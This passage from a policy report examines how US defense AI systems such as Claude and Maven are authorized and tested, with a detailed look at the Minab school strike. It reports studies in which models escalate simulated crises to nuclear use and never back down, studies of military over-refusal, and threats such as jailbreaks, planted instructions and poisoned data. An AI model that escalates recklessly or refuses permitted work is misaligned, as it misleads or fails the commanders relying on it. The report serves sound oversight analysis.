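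The outline does not cover language models, which will get a separate volume. NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists the aim as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The project took this name in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The overlays will also be optional, and organizations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

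The Defense Department took a similar approach before NIST did. David McKeown, as the department's chief information security officer, described its early overlay for AI as "a little bit more vague" than others but a start, according to Federal News Network. The department's 2025 guide is much more detailed, with pages of controls for the model and the infrastructure, but it still deals mostly with preventing attacks. The department wrote that monitoring an AI system's performance and security was of the "utmost importance", but it left the thresholds for acceptable performance to its AI office and the system's owners. Officials may accept the risk of not monitoring a system at all if they document their reasons.

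Congress addressed AI security in two sections of the annual defense law for 2026, which took effect on December 18, 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gave the department 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI. The policy has to address tampering, model theft, hidden instructions and "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Section 1513, which covers contractors, calls for security standards against poisoned data, insider threats and the theft of weights, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It also requires the department to weigh those standards against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

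These sections would help with the captured laptop and with triggers planted by an outsider, but they would do little about the lost caveat or the CDC's refusals, because neither involved an attacker.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a common framework for assessing the department's AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles, as well as security, including FedRAMP's requirements. It must also match the level of assessment to the risk of the intended use, so a model that drafts travel forms could face a lighter test than the same model in a targeting system.

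The department has until June 1, 2027, to write the framework and until January 1, 2028, to assess its major AI systems. Claude arrived on the secret network in November 2024 and was gone by October 2026, before either deadline.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) identifies other weaknesses. Congress set no minimum performance standard and left important terms undefined. It also required assessments only of systems with at least 500 users a year, though the most powerful or consequential systems may have fewer. A planning cell of 30 people could use a model to choose targets without a required assessment. Maven, which several commands use, would probably meet the threshold.

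Lawfare doubts that the department will apply the framework with as much attention to safety as the text suggests. The doubt seems reasonable given Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. But according to Lawfare, Hegseth also defined responsible AI partly as "objectively truthful" AI. An official who took that definition seriously would have to test whether a model's answers are true, which encryption does not ensure.

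Some proposals for the 2027 defense act would address behavior more directly. A summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a program for reporting and correcting AI incidents. If the definition of an incident is broad enough, an analyst who receives a bad summary could report it there. Another provision would require rules on testing and human involvement for AI that recommends or materially influences the use of force, which could cover a model that only helps prepare a target list. A third would speed up the authorization and deployment of new models, which could leave less time for testing. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October 2026, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*,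 so these provisions could still change.

### Whether security officials should judge fitness

The Defense Department's guide relieves authorizing officials of responsibility for a model's performance and assigns that subject to the department's Responsible AI Toolkit and to the organizations that use the model. Anthropic takes a compatible view, describing a model as a software component inside a certified cloud service.

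This division makes practical sense. Fitness depends on the task, and one authorization may serve dozens of commands with different tasks. A model that condenses maintenance manuals well may be dangerous in a targeting cell. Network security experts also have no special ability to judge a summary of Persian-language reports. If DISA had to approve every use of a model, commands would wait much longer to use it, and they might trust DISA's judgment on matters it knows little about.

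The objection is that people treat the authorization as a broader approval than it is. Few say outright that it shows a model's answers are reliable, and Anthropic and Palantir's 2024 announcement made no such claim, but the confusion appears in how people later use the approval. News reports that merge the separate approvals, as Fortune's did, can easily read like a judgment on Claude. The district court in California listed Claude's authorization for sensitive unclassified work as one sign that the department had seen no national security risk in Anthropic's usage restrictions. The authorization was fair evidence of the department's attitude at the time, but the cloud security review behind it was not designed to assess those restrictions.

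McKeown, speaking from inside the department, came close to making this objection. He argued that the existing cybersecurity rules were relevant to AI because they protect information, but that "there's just so much more related to AI", according to MeriTalk. He wanted a "higher-level construct" and pointed to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to AI risks that is separate from the control catalogue. The department has since produced its own version, the *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, which covers a system's trustworthiness and effectiveness. Unlike a security authorization, which every system must have, the guide is voluntary.

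That difference is the main weakness of the present arrangement. A commander can skip a voluntary guide but can't put an unauthorized system on SIPRNet, so the authorization may be the only approval anyone insists on. The department has not published the scores that models must reach in its own tests. Judging whether a model is fit for a task also takes expertise that the commands may lack. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that licensing Maven from Palantir reduces the military's incentive to build the knowledge it needs to understand such a system's risks.

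Security officials could reduce the confusion without judging a model's fitness themselves. The authorization letter could list the tasks the model has been tested on and name the person who accepted the results. A commander would then see, for example, that a model had been tested on maintenance manuals but not on target lists.

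## How model behavior is tested and what the tests have shown

The security authorization set no standard for Claude's answers, but the Defense Department and cloud providers tested each new version before the department approved it. They gave the model realistic prompts and compared its answers with baselines and human responses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic neither performed nor supervised these evaluations and only responded to the department's feedback and requests.

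### What is known about the department's tests

A baseline is a record of how a model has performed before. Suppose testers have 500 old reports and the current model identifies the right ship in 460 of them. If its replacement identifies it in only 430, the testers have a reason to reject the replacement, or at least to look at the 30 extra mistakes.

When a question has no single right answer, it helps to compare the model's answers with people's. Testers might give ten officers and the model the same crisis and ask each for a recommendation. But experts disagree, so the testers have to decide how far the model can differ from the experts' answers. If three of the ten officers recommend a show of force and the model recommends it half the time, it isn't obvious whether the model has failed.

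The court's account of the tests comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, whose company did not run them. The government could easily have corrected his description if it was wrong, but its lawyers relied on it in their own argument. It is therefore safe to believe that the tests took place. Their quality is much harder to judge because the questions, passing scores, results and number of models that failed, if any, are not public.

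Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a high score then means little. An adversary could also learn from the results where a model is weak. The department could still publish how many questions it asked, what kinds of work they covered and who graded the answers.

The official record behind the department's blacklisting of Anthropic did not discuss these tests. The department argued that a harmful change in a new version could go undetected, so it should have explained why its own testing would miss such a change. The court noted that the record contained no such explanation.

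Testing is also limited to the uses that testers expect. Anthropic said in its complaint that it had not trained or tested Claude, including Claude Gov, for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. This statement supported Anthropic's side in the dispute, but the company is well placed to know what it has tested.

### Which tests are required

The department's rules are strictest for weapons. Its 2023 directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons before the military fields them. A model that summarizes reports for a targeting cell is not a weapon under the directive, even if its summaries strongly influence which buildings the military strikes.

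Congress created an independent test office in 1983, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, so that the officials who buy a major system would not be the only ones to judge it. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing systems that contain AI. Five months later Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to give up its contractor support. He said the cuts would save $300 million a year. The office kept its legal duties, but with half the staff it has to test fewer systems or test them less thoroughly, while the department is adding AI to more of them.

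Outside the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates commercial models under voluntary agreements with their developers. When it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how easily users could get around its safeguards. They published their findings in November 2024, the same month Palantir announced that Claude was available at the secret level.

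Those tests mainly measure whether a model would give dangerous help to the wrong person. An intelligence analyst needs to know whether a model will summarize a report accurately, and a model that does well on those tests could still summarize reports inaccurately.

Developers' own testing has a similar emphasis. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists tests for deception, jailbreaks, unexpected new capabilities, and misuse such as fraud or incitement to violence. It also names CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, and the research group METR as outside evaluators. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic said the two government bodies had "materially improved the security" of its systems.

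In 2024 Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to work with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a top secret environment, according to its complaint. They tested whether Claude could help someone learn to build nuclear weapons. Specialists need a classified setting for this because many of the correct answers and some of the questions are secret. The evaluation covered only one narrow danger, but it showed that a developer and the government can test a model together on secret material, which would also be useful for intelligence work.

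| Testing | What it examines | Is it required? | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department and cloud providers, for each new Claude model | Answers to prompts that mimic real work | Yes, before the department approves the model | None |
| Tests under the autonomous weapons directive | Whole weapons, in realistic conditions | Yes, for weapons the directive covers | Few |
| The independent test office | Major systems under its oversight | Yes, for major programs | Annual reports, with some findings classified |
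| CAISI | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | No | Some |
| Anthropic's own tests | Deception, misuse and new capabilities | Not under federal law | Detailed for commercial models |
| Energy Department evaluation, 2024 | Nuclear weapons risks | No | Little detail |

### What a perfect test result can prove

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share *p* of the queries in some kind of work, and testers try *n* of those queries, chosen at random. The probability that the model gets every one right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is large, a perfect result would be very unlikely. Testers usually set the limit at 5%, so they look for the value of *p* at which

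(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called a 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the testers can't reasonably rule out. The actual rate could be far lower or even zero.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 |
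| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 300 tests without a failure, a model could still have a failure rate of 1%, which would give a command that sends it 10,000 queries a month 100 bad answers. A single failure among the 300 would raise that upper bound to about 1.6%. Such a rate might be fine for travel forms. A command would probably want tens of thousands of tests for coordinates, and people would have to write the questions and check the answers.

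The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. If testers write 30 reports and make ten slightly different versions of each, they have 300 prompts. But a model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other nine, so the real bound could be closer to 10% than to 1%.

Graders also make mistakes, and can easily overlook a missing caveat in a summary that reads well. If they notice only half of such omissions, 300 apparently perfect answers give an upper bound of 2% on the omission rate.

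Because the software draws each token at random, testers also learn little by asking a question once. If a fault appears in one answer out of 20, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing it and would need to ask 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The bound applies only to the kind of work the testers drew their questions from. Suppose they used short reports in English, but 5% of a command's queries involve long reports in Persian. If the model fails on 20% of those, the command gets another 100 bad answers per 10,000 queries, which the test results would not have predicted. The same problem arises when Palantir rewrites AIP's standing instructions or connects a new database.

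The bound is even weaker when there is an adversary, because it assumes that future queries resemble the test questions. Someone who plants misleading text in a captured document is looking for an input that makes the model fail.

### Testing after installation

A command can avoid some of these problems by checking work the model has already done. If reviewers draw 300 answers at random from last month's 10,000 and compare each with its source documents, the bound applies to the command's real reports, users and instructions. At 15 minutes per answer, this takes 75 hours, or about two weeks for one person. That is a modest amount of work for a system that supports military planning, but the reviewers need to know the subject, and people with that knowledge usually have little time to spare.

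The review also depends on logs that contain full prompts and answers. Claude Gov's stored risk scores would be a poor substitute because they rate only prompts. A command could also keep a fixed set of questions with known answers and run it whenever the model, the instructions or the connected tools change.

The public record describes testing of new Claude models before the department approves them, but no regular reviews of this kind afterwards. Commands may have carried out such reviews on classified networks, but neither Anthropic nor the government mentioned any in the parts of the lawsuit that dealt with testing, where they would have been relevant.

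### Experiments on military tasks

Since the official results are secret, most public evidence comes from researchers who test commercial models on invented scenarios. In one of the best-known early experiments, from 2024, language models ran simulated countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and even to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern.

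Another 2024 experiment, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on individual actions and could be more aggressive. The models in these studies are now obsolete, and later researchers have mostly used the same designs with newer models.

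**Escalation.** The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and Scale AI published a benchmark in 2025 with 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' answers also varied with the country they represented, and their answers for the United States were among the most aggressive.

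This benchmark is unusually relevant because Claude 3.5 was one of the two model families Palantir had installed at the secret level. The comparison is less than fair to Meta because the 8B model was the smallest in the Llama 3.1 family. The benchmark also required models to choose from a list. An officer who asks an open question may get a longer answer with warnings and alternatives, and might draw a different conclusion from it.

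*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* then tested whether users could reduce escalation themselves. It reused the design of an earlier war game with two changes that required no technical skill and did not alter the models' weights. Escalation fell substantially, and the paper concluded that calls to keep language models out of national security work were premature.

The result is encouraging for a command that can't retrain its model. But if a small change in the setup can make a model much less aggressive, another could make it more aggressive, perhaps by accident. Testers would have to evaluate the model with the exact instructions that AIP adds to each prompt, and test it again when those instructions change.

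*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing countries in a nuclear crisis. In 20 of them, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, but all-out nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and crises moved faster when both sides' threats were credible. Even under acute pressure, no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

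These numbers are hard to apply directly to Maven because the models were playing heads of state, while a military user is more likely to ask for a summary or a list of options. The sample is also small, with twenty-one games among three models, and repeated games between the same pair are not independent. The study compared the models' conduct with theories of nuclear strategy, not with human teams playing the same game, so it can't show that people would have been more restrained. The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction and escalated the crisis because that makes a more dramatic story.

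The absence of any accommodation is harder to explain away. A planning assistant that never suggests backing down would give a commander an incomplete list of options, even if each option was sensible. The department could test for this fairly easily with its own prompts. Researchers are also testing more than escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes scenarios on the spread of nuclear weapons and on arms control, where the cautious choice is often to negotiate.

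**Consistency.** In 2024, Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth asked five models for written advice in a military crisis and measured how much each model's answers to the same question differed. All five were inconsistent, and some pairs of answers recommended courses of action with little or nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random sampling did. The experiment is old for this field, but its finding about wording is still a good reason for testers to ask each question in several ways, since two staff officers with the same problem will rarely word it identically.

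In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for the military, tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. One model refused 98.2% of the questions outright, the highest rate of any model tested. Others gave evasive answers to as many as 21.3% of the questions.

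The researchers then removed most of the refusals from a model that had already been trained for military work. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its accuracy on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. This suggests that a developer can make a model refuse far less often with little loss of general skill. The higher answer rate does not show that the extra answers were right, or that the model should have given all of them. EdgeRunner sells an alternative to the models that refused, so it had an interest in showing that the problem was serious.

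Those figures can't be applied to Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to refuse less. They do help explain why Anthropic built it.

**Targeting and intelligence analysis.** Public evidence is weakest in this area, where errors can be most serious. The most often quoted figure is about image recognition. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Defense Department data cited by Air Force Times. Bloomberg published those figures in 2024. They don't measure how well Claude or ChatGPT summarizes a report.

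No public experiment has tested the whole chain, in which image software labels an object, a database supplies its history, a language model summarizes both and an officer decides what to do. A mistake can enter at any step, and later steps may hide it. For example, a model's clear, confident summary of an outdated record makes the record look more reliable than it is.

### The strike on a school in Minab

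On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, recorded at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

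The military was using Maven heavily at the time. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Maven still included Claude one day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the model.

The official target database had an outdated record of the school, which stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times but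 nobody updated the database.

That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing officials involved in an unreleased internal review, that the review blamed the Minab school strike on faulty intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and excessive reliance on Maven. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the details. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped staff put together and check proposed target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent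 intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab record.

Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had meanwhile shrunk from ten people to one, and no official with that job reviewed the site. The staff losses and the reliance on software probably made each other worse, because people who assume that a program checks for stale data have less reason to notice that the staff who used to check are gone.

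Erfan's headline overstates the findings, and so does the title of the French report *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. That title names Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike, but the report's summary lists the use of Maven as one of several contributing factors. Staff can rely too much on a program even when it works as designed.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan reasonably treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike, but Palantir may never have promised such a check. In that case, the problem was users' mistaken belief about what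 the software did, which training or a clear on-screen warning could have corrected.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said the department's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account. The platform may not have been Maven, or the alerts may have shown only that a record was old, while some staff expected Maven to detect that its contents were wrong. If nobody received a warning, the software needed a better check, but another warning might not have helped if staff were already dismissing the ones they received.

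Early in the inquiry, investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistaken strike on an Iranian school. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. According to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, anonymous officials told the Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable. Semafor's sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people.

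The Decoder's account is less cautious and less specific than the Times'. It says that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck about that many targets that day, so the report may have credited Claude with the output of the whole targeting process.

When officials say AI was not to blame, they may mean a language model, image recognition or Maven as a whole. Bloomberg's later finding about staff relying on Maven is compatible with the earlier denials if the officials meant only that no model had picked the school. The published accounts don't establish whether Claude processed the Minab record. It could have summarized the record, ranked it among other targets or never received it.

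According to Amnesty International USA, Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he did not know whether or how Anthropic's software had helped to select targets in Iran. He pointed to the human who makes the final decision, which Amnesty criticized as shifting the blame to the military. His answer is believable, because Anthropic can't see the department's prompts.

The military itself may not have complete records. Airwars reported that, when asked about a man killed during US strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Those strikes took place before Palantir installed Claude, and record-keeping may have improved since. If it has not, even the unreleased report on Minab may not show what a language model contributed.

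Crootof (2026) is titled *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the program behind the software, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Both are right that officers had a duty to check, and that identifying a school with a visible playground did not require advanced technology. But commanders chose the software and the pace, so they are also responsible for how staff used Maven.

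Testing Claude alone would probably not have exposed this weakness, because a model that accurately summarizes a record that reads "naval facility" has done what a tester would normally want. To find the problem, testers would have had to deliberately put outdated records into Maven, ask real staff to work through them at wartime speed, and count how many went unnoticed. They would also have needed many trials, since even 300 without a miss would not rule out an error rate of 1%, or ten wrong targets in a day of 1,000 strikes.
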